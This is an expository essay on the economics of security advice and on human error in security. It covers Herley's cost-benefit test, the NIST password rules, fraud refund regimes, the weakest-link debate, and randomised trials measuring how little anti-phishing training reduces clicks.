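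Advice can also fail Herley's test for a whole population but pass it easily for part of that population when people face different risks. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* gives a hypothetical example in which Mechanical Turk offers its workers two-factor login. A quarter of the workers face a 20% yearly risk of being hacked, the rest face a 1% risk, and the codes stop half the attacks. Requiring codes from everyone would cost $275 a week per 1,000 workers and save $148. If only those who stood to gain used them, the cost would fall to $32 and the saving to $128. The researchers stress that they chose the risks arbitrarily.

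A hijacked email account can also harm other people, and business email compromise is the best available measure of that harm. Adding all of those losses to the losses from phishing brings the total to the equivalent of about 56 minutes of each user's time per year, or nine seconds a day. A daily one-second check would then be worthwhile if it prevented about a ninth of the losses, but a daily one-minute check would still take too long. Nine seconds is probably an overestimate, because a criminal can often imitate a supplier without stealing anyone's password.

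### Can users be wrong to refuse?

People ignoring advice doesn't prove that the advice is bad. In the simulated bank experiment, participants who declined the code at the highest risk gave up an expected $2.25 to save a few minutes. Ordinary users have even less information, since they seldom find out how a thief got into an account or whether a precaution would have stopped the thief.

Herley's 2009 abstract called users' rejection of security advice entirely rational. He was more careful in *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), where he said of stronger passwords, "What's unclear is whether the benefit is greater or less than the cost." The later statement fits his evidence better. He had shown that some advice costs more than it can possibly save, but for much of the rest he had only pointed out that nobody had measured the benefit.

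*Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) explains why it is so hard to settle whether a security rule is necessary. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure. If an expert claims that people must change their passwords every 90 days to be safe, and someone keeps the same password for ten years without trouble, the expert can reply that this person has been lucky so far. New attacks can therefore keep adding rules that no amount of uneventful experience can remove.

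His point doesn't show that any particular rule is useless, and a missing measurement is no more evidence against a rule than for it. Advisers can address the problem by making claims that a trial could disprove, such as "this rule lowers the victimisation rate by a tenth", instead of "this rule is necessary for safety", which is compatible with any result. The testable claim also gives a value for Δp, the reduction in the victimisation rate, which Herley's test requires. Advisers who want users to spend time on a rule should be able to offer at least a rough estimate of Δp.

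### What became of the password rules

Some of the advice Herley attacked now contradicts official US guidance. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, bar sites that follow them from requiring passwords to mix letters, digits and symbols, and from making users change passwords on a schedule. Sites must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

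The previous edition said only that sites should not require regular changes. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon. They also tend to alter the old password predictably, for example by adding one to a number, so a thief who knows the old password can often guess the new one. If so, the benefit of forced changes is small and may be negative, and the rule fails Herley's test even if users' time is worth nothing. NIST reached the same conclusion as Herley for a different reason, since it objected that the rule works badly rather than that it takes too long.

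The guidelines move much of the work from users to sites. When someone chooses a password, the site must check it against a list of common, expected or stolen passwords and reject any match. It must limit wrong guesses and store passwords in a form that is slow to crack if a thief copies the database. It must also let people use password managers, which can invent and remember passwords. This helps with the rule against reuse, which Herley found the most demanding. The site's check can catch a password that has already leaked elsewhere, but a reused password that leaks later will still be a danger.

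NIST accepted only part of Herley's critique. He thought a six-digit PIN would be enough on a site that locks out guessers, but NIST requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only check and at least eight when there is a second one. A 15-character password is a burden to choose and to type from memory, but users no longer have to replace it every few months.

### Who pays for fraud now

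In the United States, Regulation E's $50 liability limit protects customers when a phisher steals and uses their bank password, but generally not when a scammer persuades them to send the money. Cryptocurrency investment scams, which caused $7.2 billion in reported losses in 2025 according to the FBI, work by persuasion, so their victims usually cannot get a refund from their bank. American consumers therefore have much less protection against the scams that take the most money than against the password theft that most security advice describes.

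Since 7 October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund consumers, very small businesses and charities tricked into sending money from one UK account to another. The limit is £85,000 a claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100. Firms can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected those customers' ability to protect themselves. The rules don't cover card payments, transfers abroad or cryptocurrency payments.

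A British customer who loses £5,000 in this way may therefore bear only £100 of it, while an American who sends $5,000 to a scammer may bear the whole loss. If each considers only their own money, a warning about such scams is worth far more to the American. Refunds could make some customers careless, which the £100 and the exception for gross negligence are meant to discourage.

The British rules also split the cost of refunds equally between the bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it. Before the rules took effect, a bank could hold accounts for thieves and leave the losses mostly to the victims and their banks. Now the receiving bank pays half of each refund, so it can save money by finding and closing those accounts, which doesn't require training customers.

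## Are users the weakest link?

Britain's refund rules treat a successful scam as partly the banks' failure. Security professionals have more often blamed users, calling them the weakest link. On this view, one gullible employee can make a company unsafe even if its software is excellent.

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, wrote in 2000 that "people are the weakest link in the chain", which helped to popularise the phrase. Kevin Mitnick, then perhaps the world's most famous hacker, told a US Senate committee that he had obtained more passwords by tricking people than by cracking the passwords. He later said that companies wasted the millions they spent on firewalls and encryption, because none of it dealt with the people. *Transforming the “Weakest Link”* (Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich, 2001) quotes both men before disagreeing with them. Security Boulevard's *The Humanity of Data Breaches*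 (2025) still uses the phrase to explain why so many breaches involve people.

### What the 62% counts

People usually cite a figure from Verizon, an American telephone company that publishes a yearly study of security breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that clean up after attacks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches and finds a "human element" in 62% of them, up from 60% a year earlier, a change Verizon considers too small to analyse. The share was 68% in 2024, when SANS Institute, which sells security training, concluded in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) that people "represent the greatest risk to an organization".

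The category covers breaches in which someone played an unintentional part, so it leaves out employees who steal data on purpose. Its main components in Verizon's 2025 edition, as listed by the security company DomainTools, are below. The examples are illustrations.

| Component | Share of breaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential abuse | 32% | A thief logs in with a stolen or guessed password |
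| Social actions | 23% | An employee falls for a phishing email |
| Errors | 14% | Someone sends a file to the wrong person |
| Malware interaction | 7% | An employee opens an infected attachment |

The shares add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several of these. The largest component doesn't require anyone to have been fooled at work. A thief may have found the password in another company's leaked database, and the employee may have done nothing more than reuse it years earlier. The employer also contributed by running a login page that accepted a password alone.

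The most common way into an organisation is now a flaw in its software. Excluding errors and deliberate misuse by insiders, 31% of breaches in the 2026 data began with a software flaw, 16% with phishing and 13% with credential abuse. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, often over the telephone. Attackers also use stolen credentials later in an attack, and credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of these breaches.

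People are responsible for many of the software flaws too. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Someone decided what to repair first, or how many people to employ for repairs, but the four components in the table don't include those decisions. Wendy Nather, then at the login-security company Duo, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Humans the Weakest Link in the Security Chain?* that humans are always the weakest link, but that those humans may be the people who design and build the technology. If so, a company can't use the 62% to decide whether to train its users or improve its systems.

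### Why people broke the password rules

BT's help-desk costs were rising when it asked Angela Sasse to find out why its staff had so much trouble with passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The User Is Not the Enemy*. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) became the best-known reply to the weakest-link view. Adams and Sasse collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire, about half from a technology company and the rest from users around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm.

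Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so everyone who answered it reported doing so, and the true share could be anywhere from half to all.

The interviews suggest why. One employee had to change a password every month and couldn't remember the latest one without a note. Others used a series such as name1, name2 and name3, which satisfied the rule but made the passwords easy to confuse, so they wrote those down as well. The technology company required individual passwords even for group work, where staff thought a shared password made more sense. The construction firm used group passwords, which its staff firmly rejected for personal material such as email. Staff at both companies cared about who could see what, but wanted passwords that matched the way they worked.

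Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security departments see users breaking rules, conclude that the users are careless, and write stricter rules. The stricter rules take more effort to follow, so users find more ways around them. Beautement and colleagues later described the same process with the compliance budget.

But Adams and Sasse also found ignorance among users. One employee thought a stranger would have little chance of guessing his wife's maiden name. Others considered customer databases less sensitive than personnel files. Security departments had told users very little, partly because the departments thought explaining a safeguard would help people defeat it. Adams and Sasse therefore wanted more user training as well as better design. They objected to blaming users for breaking rules that nobody had explained and that often made their work harder.

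The study relies on what people said about themselves, and it can't show how often a written-down password led to a theft. Research by Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich adds records of behaviour. BT's security staff believed that a few careless employees, who asked for six or more password resets a month, were causing most of the trouble. But in six months of help-desk logs, 91.7% of resets came from everyone else, which refutes that belief. Sasse and colleagues also infer that more than 90% of users couldn't cope with their passwords, but that doesn't follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not of users.

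In a separate survey of 144 BT employees, the average person had 16 passwords at work. Interviews and the login records of a student system showed that people seldom forgot a password completely. They remembered most of it, typed an old one, or typed the one for another system. Similar items interfere with each other in memory, so a company that asks staff to learn many passwords and keep replacing them should expect these mistakes even from those who are trying hard.

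Sasse and colleagues give examples of how a sensible response to a bad rule can later look like carelessness. An aircraft designer needs six systems, each with its own strong password that changes every month. One Sunday she can't recall one of them, nobody is there to help, and she misses a deadline. After her boss reprimands her, she keeps a list under her mouse mat, where a spy working as a cleaner finds it. In another company, support staff regularly ask employees for their passwords because the PCs have no administrator accounts, so the request sounds normal when a hacker telephones and claims to be from support. An investigator could call either employee the weakest link, but a replacement would be in the same position.

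### Where to stop the explanation

When an employee clicks a phishing link and types a password into the fake page, a breach follows only if the mail filter let the message through, the login service accepts the stolen password, and the account has access to something worth stealing. If any one of these conditions is missing, the same mistake does little or no harm. An investigator who names the employee as the cause has chosen one of four necessary conditions. There may be good reasons for that choice, but the sequence of events alone doesn't justify it.

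A chain is also a poor picture of these defences. A chain fails when any link fails, whereas this attack succeeds only when every defence fails. Suppose the filter misses 10% of fake messages, 2% of the people who receive one type in their password, the login service always accepts it, and half of the accounts have valuable access. The chance that a given message causes a breach is then

0.10 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.001,

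or one in 1,000. Halving any of the four numbers would halve the risk, and a login service that refused everything a fake site could collect would reduce this risk to zero.

The chain metaphor does fit the staff as a group, because an attacker who reaches 100 people needs only one of them. If each person independently has a 2% chance of giving up a password, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Training that halved each person's chance would lower this to 63%. To get it below 10%, each person's chance would have to fall to about 0.1%. Schneier and Mitnick were therefore right that someone will usually fall for the trick. That is a strong reason to build systems in which one person's mistake isn't enough to let an attacker in. Schneier himself moved in this direction in his 2016 essay *Stop Trying to Fix the User*, where he blamed security designs that demand unnatural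 behaviour from people.

Verizon also traces particular breaches to causes other than users. Many of the prominent cloud breaches of 2025 that involved outside suppliers resulted from a missing second login check, credentials nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. In one set of cloud data, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account with the second check turned off. Even for plain errors, Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) does not blame employees, whom it describes as victims of complicated technology as much as their employers are.

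### What safety engineers learned about error

Sasse and colleagues compare the weakest-link view to an older attitude in safety engineering, when a finding of "human error" was often enough to close an investigation. Safety engineers had largely abandoned that attitude by the end of the 1980s.

In a standard example from the Second World War, pilots of several American aircraft, including the B-17 bomber, kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose controls were separated and worked differently, didn't make the mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other so pilots could tell them apart by touch. More training might have made the pilots more careful, but the comparison with the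 C-47 showed that different controls could prevent the mistake without extra care.

The British psychologist James Reason, whose 1990 book *Human Error* Sasse and colleagues cite, argued more generally that the person at the controls often inherits faults left by designers, maintenance crews and managers, sometimes years earlier. An error is therefore a symptom, and an investigator should ask what made it easy to commit and what allowed it to do so much damage.

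The comparison with aircraft controls is limited because phishers study each new safeguard and look for a way around it. A design that only makes mistakes less likely may therefore not work for long. This problem affects user training even more, as the growing list of tricks with web addresses showed. The safest designs leave the attacker with nothing to gain from a user's mistake.

In *Moving from a "human-as-problem" to a "human-as-solution" cybersecurity mindset* (2019), Verena Zimmermann and Karen Renaud applied newer ideas from safety research to cybersecurity. They examined how governments, companies and hackers describe security, and found that all three generally treat people as a problem. The usual response is to add rules and controls that restrict everybody, as though anyone might be malicious. Zimmermann and Renaud would start by assuming that people mean well, and would study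 what they do when things go right as well as when they go wrong. If 95 employees ignore a fake invoice, three report it and two pay it, most companies investigate the two who paid. A company that followed Zimmermann and Renaud's advice would also ask how the three recognised it, and would make reporting easier for the 95 who ignored it.

Their proposal is plausible, but they illustrated it with a fictional organisation rather than testing it in a real one. Kirlappos and colleagues' work on shadow security does support the assumption of good intentions.

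### What security chiefs think

Many of the executives who run corporate security haven't adopted this view. Jonas Hielscher and colleagues (2023) held five workshops over eight months with 30 members of a Swiss group of chief information security officers. The participants mostly took "human-centred security" to mean products they could buy, namely awareness courses and simulated phishing. When security failed, they tended to blame either senior management or employees.

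The paper's title, "Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough", expresses the older view. It reverses the argument about effort by treating a complaint that security takes too much time as evidence that the employee needs another course, which takes more. Hielscher and colleagues also found that security chiefs often lacked the power to change the systems that caused the friction. A chief who can buy a course but can't redesign the payments system will naturally see the problem as one of training. The study covered thirty people from one national group, so it can't show how common these opinions are elsewhere. However, the abstract of *Users are not stupid*, a guide for security professionals, warns that misconceptions in the profession still keep people from becoming active partners in security.

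Nearly 20 years after her study with Adams, Sasse still found many security measures that took up people's time for little discernible benefit (*Can We Make People Value IT security?*, 2017).

### Decisions that people still have to make

Defenders of training reply that designers can't remove every risky decision. A help desk gets calls from people who say they have lost their phones and can't log in. Some are attackers, but refusing every caller would lock out real employees. Someone in accounts has to decide whether a supplier has really changed banks. Filters will also miss some messages. *Still treating users as the enemy*, published on Bentham's Gaze, acknowledges this while criticising how companies handle phishing.

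Recent attacks strengthen this reply. Verizon found that a significant number of prominent ransomware attacks, in which criminals demand money after locking or stealing data, began with pretexting. In simulated attacks, the median success rate by voice or text message was 40% higher than by email, although the voice and text figures come from only 35 campaigns. Verizon adds that this kind of attack is hard to train for, because support staff are paid to be helpful and the attacker can answer their doubts on the spot.

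But Verizon's suggested remedy is mostly design, in the form of business rules that suit each department's work. For example, if nobody may reset a login based on a phone call alone, the help desk doesn't have to judge whether a caller sounds honest. People will still have to handle exceptions, and they need to know why the rule exists so that an insistent caller can't talk them out of it. The defenders' reply therefore supports specific training for people with specific powers, such as resetting logins or approving payments, much more than it supports a general course for everybody.

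Telling general staff to avoid links in suspicious emails has the same problem that Adams and Sasse found with passwords. Bentham's Gaze points out that the advice conflicts with how the technology works and with what employees' jobs require. Someone who reads invoices or job applications all day can't treat every message from a stranger as an attack.

### Blame, reports and money

How a company explains a security mistake affects what happens in the hours after it. An employee who has just typed a password into a fake page may be the only person in the company who suspects anything. If the employee calls the security team promptly, the team could close the attacker's session before the attacker does much. In Verizon's 2025 data, attackers had typically been inside for 24 days before anyone discovered them, excluding breaches the attackers disclosed themselves. An employee who expects a reprimand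 has a reason to say nothing, and phishing tests that leave staff stressed or distrustful can add to that reluctance.

Aviation dealt with this problem by protecting people who come forward. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and a prompt report usually spares them a penalty unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. An employer could similarly spare an employee who reports a click within the hour but discipline one who knowingly sells a password.

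How a company explains a phishing incident also affects what it spends money on afterward. A review that stops at the employee who clicked will probably recommend another training course, while one that also examines the login service and the account's permissions may recommend phishing-resistant authentication or narrower access, which a different department would pay for. Companies can reasonably buy both, but the course is worth buying only if it makes people less likely to hand over a password, and researchers can test that directly.

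## How much does training reduce successful phishing?

Researchers have tested the effect of training directly in several trials on ordinary staff at work. They trained some employees, chosen at random, left the rest untrained, and sent both groups the same fake phishing emails. The difference in click rates gives a rough value for Δp, the reduction in the victimisation rate that Herley's test requires. In most of the trials, training helped a little or not at all, and in one the trained staff did worse.

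### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 full-time employees of the hospital system from January to October 2023. Every employee received one fake email on about one day in each of eight months. The emails used ten lures, or stories meant to get a click, such as a traffic ticket or a change to the vacation policy.

The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups of almost 4,000 people each. People in four of the groups saw a lesson whenever they clicked a lure. Two of the lessons were static pages, and two were interactive, with questions to answer. One lesson of each kind gave general advice, while the other pointed out the warning signs in the email the person had just clicked. The fifth group, the control, saw an ordinary "page not found" error. People within each group received the lures in different orders, so no lesson could look good merely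 because its group got easier emails.

The table shows seven of the ten lures. The last column averages the four trained groups.

| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
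| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of lure affected click rates far more than training did. Across all groups, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the Outlook email and 30.8% clicked on the vacation policy email. Averaged over the ten lures, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group (roughly 12% versus just under 14%). Training made the largest relative difference for the login-account email, which few people fell for anyway, and almost no difference for the vacation policy email.

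The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allowed for the lure, the month and each person's earlier clicks. It gave an odds ratio of 0.905, meaning that training lowered the odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) by 9.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.863 to 0.950. A ratio of 1 would mean that training made no difference, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the effect is small, since it would lower a click rate of 13.8% by only about one percentage point.

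UC San Diego's press release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, reports that training lowered the likelihood of clicking by 2%, which is a rounded-up figure in percentage points. Training prevented about an eighth of all clicks based on the raw averages, or a twelfth based on the model's figure. If it cut consumers' losses from phishing by an eighth, it would save each of them about 44 seconds of the 5.8 minutes a year estimated earlier. An employer can lose far more per victim, so the same reduction could be worth much more to it.

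One reason for the small effect is that few people received a lesson in any given month, and fewer read it. In a typical campaign, only the 10% or so of recipients who clicked were shown a lesson. Depending on the lesson, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks tracking may account for some of those. Staff completed only 24% of lessons. People seeing a lesson for the first time finished it about as often as people who had seen one before, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the low completion rate.

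Avoiding one fake email was also poor evidence that someone didn't need training. In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had ignored the first seven emails.

The same trial allowed a weaker test of annual awareness training. Employees took the course at different times, so on the day of each fake email some had just finished it and others were overdue. People who had taken it recently did not click less, as they should have if the course helped and then wore off. For every additional 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no change and, if anything, a slight decrease over time.

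This comparison can't rule out a permanent benefit, since the hospital system had no group that never took the course. But a permanent benefit seems unlikely, because in earlier studies cited by Ho and colleagues, people's scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back to their starting level within four or five months.

### Does finishing an interactive lesson help?

In the trial's most encouraging result, people who finished an interactive lesson were less likely to click on later emails than people who were offered the same kind of lesson but didn't finish it (odds ratio 0.809, confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). If the lesson caused that difference, getting everyone to finish one might lower the odds of clicking by about 19%.

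People decided for themselves whether to finish the lessons. Someone who works through a set of security questions in the middle of a working day may already be more careful than someone who closes the page, and so would have clicked on fewer phishing links afterwards even without a lesson. Randomly assigning the lessons doesn't remove this selection effect, because people still chose whether to finish them.

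Ho and colleagues' results suggest that selection isn't the whole explanation. If people who finish lessons do better only because they are more careful, those who finished a static lesson should also have done better later, but they didn't (odds ratio 1.059, with an interval that includes 1). Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, though only people who keep clicking can complete several.

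That argument holds only if both formats select the same kind of person, and they may not. Staff can finish a static lesson by scrolling to the bottom and clicking a button, but they must answer every question to finish an interactive one. They completed 24% to 33% of the static lessons and 16% to 24% of the interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive lessons may have been more diligent.

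Comparing everyone assigned to each format avoids the problem, and it shows almost no difference. The interactive groups clicked on about 12.0% of emails and the static groups on about 12.1%. But the interactive lesson may still work for people who finish it. If one person in ten had finished it and each of them then clicked 19% less, the whole group's click rate would have fallen only from 12% to about 11.8%, which is too little to notice. To find out whether it does work, an employer would have to make a random half of its staff finish an interactive lesson and compare them with the other half.

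### Trials at other organisations

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Andrew Rozema and James Davis of Purdue University tested training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Employees assigned to training had to finish it. About half watched videos and took a quiz. Almost all the others did the same and then practised on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 had no training until the trial was over. Everyone received one fake phishing email within three months.

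The trained staff clicked slightly more often than the control group (10.5% against 9.8%) and reported the email slightly more often (9.7% against 8.9%), but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the control group was small, the margin of error on the difference in clicks is nearly three percentage points either way. The result therefore rules out a large benefit but is compatible with the 1.7-point benefit found in San Diego.

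There was one sign of a benefit, on emails that were hard to detect. The firm's security staff had graded each email as easy, medium or hard on a NIST scale. Relative to the control group, trained staff did nine to ten points better on the hard emails than on the easy ones, partly because they did worse than the control group on the easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the firm spread the emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard one, and a dozen clicks more or fewer would noticeably change the result.

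Their earlier results show that small groups can be misleading. In a poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) said that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% compared with the control group, based on data from about 4,000 people. In the full data, the increase was 11%, small enough to be due to chance.

*Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) also found no significant effect. The researchers sent three rounds of fake phishing emails to 1,359 employees and tried four ways of presenting the lesson. Many participants clicked on all three links or on none, whether or not they had been trained. Because so many closed the lesson without reading it, the trial couldn't show whether the content was any good. Vanderbilt University quotes the researchers as writing that immediate feedback isn't enough if people never read it.

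*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports the result least favourable to training. In the study, a large logistics, finance and transport company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as typing a password into a fake site or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). The other half saw no training page.

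The half offered training clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. The half offered training also took about 27% more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155), which matter more than clicks. In a questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the training page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the page had blocked a real attack. This could explain the result, but the explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. The lesson was also voluntary and mostly text, like the static pages in San Diego.

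The same experiment also tested a short notice above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious. The third of the staff who saw this warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer than the 3,964 clicks from the third who saw no warning. The reduction would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the company put warnings only on its own fake emails, so staff had no chance to get used to seeing them on harmless ones.

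A later, shorter trial found some benefit, but it probably didn't come from the teaching. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a Swiss company sent three fake phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. The researchers focused on the employees who typed login details into a fake site at least once. In the control group, ten of these 127 employees entered their details all three times, compared with one of 151 among those who saw an immediate lesson. The lesson made no significant difference to how often they clicked.

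Another group received no lesson, but after a first mistake they got an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second would mean compulsory training. Only two of 136 gave up their details all three times, and this group also clicked less often. The warning worked at least as well as the lesson. Sending the lesson the next morning worked as well as showing it immediately, and people who got the delayed lesson clicked significantly less often than the control group. Neither compulsory training after a second mistake nor a box of chocolates for correctly reporting an email added any measurable benefit.

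Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. Most of the 25 employees they interviewed hadn't read the lesson, and the few who did read it said they already knew the material. The employees clicked because they were hurrying through their mail. The trial never tested a plain reminder, since every warning also carried a threat, but a reminder effect would help explain why results differ between trials. Researchers found a benefit when emails came about two weeks apart, a small one when they came monthly in San Diego, and none when they came roughly every two months in the 15-month trial. A reminder that fades within weeks would produce that pattern, but so might other differences between the three employers.

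### Why some studies find larger effects

Many earlier studies favour training. In laboratory experiments, people usually get better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones right after a lesson. But the volunteers have agreed to spend time on the lesson, 15 minutes in one study, and they know they are looking for fakes. People at work are busy with other tasks, and half of the lessons in San Diego ended within about ten seconds.

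Some field studies are favourable too. In *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training* (2008), Kumaraguru and colleagues used a comic strip to teach employees of a Portuguese company how phishing works. Click rates fell over time in that study and in a more recent one by Hillman and colleagues, but according to Ho and colleagues, neither compared the fall with a true control group. Ho and colleagues also describe a study in which Siadati and colleagues sent 19,000 employees random selections from 26 lures and used a regression model to estimate the effect of training. The study concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive emails, but the employer hadn't decided at random who was trained.

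Without a control group, a company can mistake the effect of a weaker or stronger lure for the effect of training. Suppose it sends the vacation-policy email in January, trains everyone, and sends the Outlook email in June. If its staff behave like those in San Diego, the click rate will fall from 30.8% to 1.8%, and the company can report a 94% improvement even if nobody learned anything. If it sent the emails in the opposite order, the click rate would rise 17-fold after the same training.

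Researchers knew about this problem early. The research organisation MITRE (2011), where two of the researchers on the trial by Caputo and colleagues worked, said in slides on the trial's design that it was imperative for the emails to be equally effective in every round. That is hard to arrange in advance. NIST's scale helps, and in the trial by Rozema and Davis click rates rose from 7.0% for emails that were easy to spot to 15.0% for hard ones. But this difference also means that a security department could meet a target for click rates by choosing easier emails. A control group solves the problem more simply, because an email's difficulty affects trained and untrained staff alike.

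Elaborate statistics are a poor substitute for an untrained comparison group. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so there was no untrained group. People who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for people who didn't. This might mean that the lesson backfired, or just that some people click more than others.

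The estimates depended heavily on the method. With one standard method, clicking and then seeing the lesson appeared to lower the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points, but the researchers dismiss this result as a known distortion. With another, it appeared to raise the chance by 11.6 points. After allowing for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that the true effect is an increase of between 1.4 and 7.1 points. Even if that is right, it combines the effects of clicking and seeing the lesson, and these records can't show what clicking without a lesson would have done.

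Their comparison of lessons is more useful for designing training. The increase nearly disappeared after lessons that covered the emotions and mental shortcuts phishers exploit and also urged people to report suspicious emails. Each lesson was paired with one fake email, so the email may account for some of the difference.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, haven't settled how much training helps. Lain and colleagues (2024) describe the large ones as inconclusive on whether added knowledge is what helps. Pooling can average out chance errors, but it can't make up for the control groups that the original studies lacked. The randomised trials deserve more weight. They suggest that training lowers the click rate by between zero and a couple of percentage points, and the 15-month trial is evidence that a badly received lesson can do harm.

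### When one click is enough

An attacker may need only one employee, as the earlier example of 100 people showed. The same calculation shows what the effect measured in San Diego is worth. If n people each click independently with probability c, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

Take an untrained click rate of 10% and suppose that training lowers it by 1.7 points, to 8.3%.

| People targeted | At least one click, untrained | At least one click, trained |
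|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Training prevents the first click in about one in 18 attacks on 20 people, and in almost no attacks on 100. To reduce the chance that at least one of 100 people clicks to even 50%, the click rate would have to fall to 0.7%, lower than any group achieved on any lure in San Diego.

Clicks aren't really independent, because everyone receives the same lure and some lures work much better than others. In a group of 20 people, the chance that at least one clicks is more than 99.9% for the vacation-policy email and about 31% for the Outlook email. An attacker can choose the more effective lure or try several.

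This calculation understates the value of training against some attacks. When each victim adds a separate loss, as when a thief redirects individual employees' pay, the number of people who click matters more than whether anyone does. Training would then lower the expected number of clicks among 100 people from 10 to 8.3, and losses would fall too. The same reduction helps very little against an attacker who needs only one working account.

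### Passwords, reports and real losses

Some people click a phishing link to see whether the site looks genuine and then leave, so a click doesn't always mean the attack succeeded. In the university records that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of recipients clicked, but only 3.0% submitted login details in the campaigns that asked for them. At the Swiss company, the immediate lesson reduced repeated password entry without significantly reducing clicks, so counting only clicks, as the San Diego trial did, could miss a real benefit. It could also miss harm, since the trained staff in the 15-month trial did worse on dangerous actions than on clicks. Password entry is an imperfect measure too, because neither of the companies that worked with Lain and colleagues checked whether the passwords were real, and some people may have typed nonsense.

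Click rates also don't measure whether employees report phishing to the security team, which is the most useful thing they can do. Sending an attack to more employees makes at least one click more likely, but it also makes a report more likely, and one report may be enough to alert the company.

In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues added a "report" button to the email program. More than 4,000 participants used it at least once, and the rate of reporting didn't fall during the trial. About 10% of the reports on a fake email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if an attacker sent a phishing email to 100 employees, between eight and 25 would report it. On those figures, the chance of at least one report is between 55% and 92% within five minutes, and at least 90% within half an hour.

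Besides simulated phishing emails, employees also reported real ones, sending in 918 reports in the last five months. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. A quick report lets the security team delete the other copies before more people open them.

People also report a lot of harmless mail. Of the 7,191 reports that weren't about the company's own fake phishing emails, 3,531 were about legitimate messages and 2,371 about spam or newsletters. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to examine by hand. Without the software, it would have had to examine about 16 a day.

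Users don't always report a phishing email before someone clicks on it. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, the typical report took 21 minutes. For nine of the 17 lures that drew both reports and clicks, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. For the other eight, the security team would have heard only after the first click, though it could still have limited the damage by closing the affected account.

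Measurements show that alert staff with an easy reporting button report phishing, but it is much less clear that training increases reporting. Rozema and Davis found no significant increase in reports among trained employees, and the 15-month trial gave everyone the button without testing whether training made people use it more. People in that trial reported more often if they heard back that an earlier report had been correct. A thank-you message can be sent automatically and takes the recipient only the time to read it.

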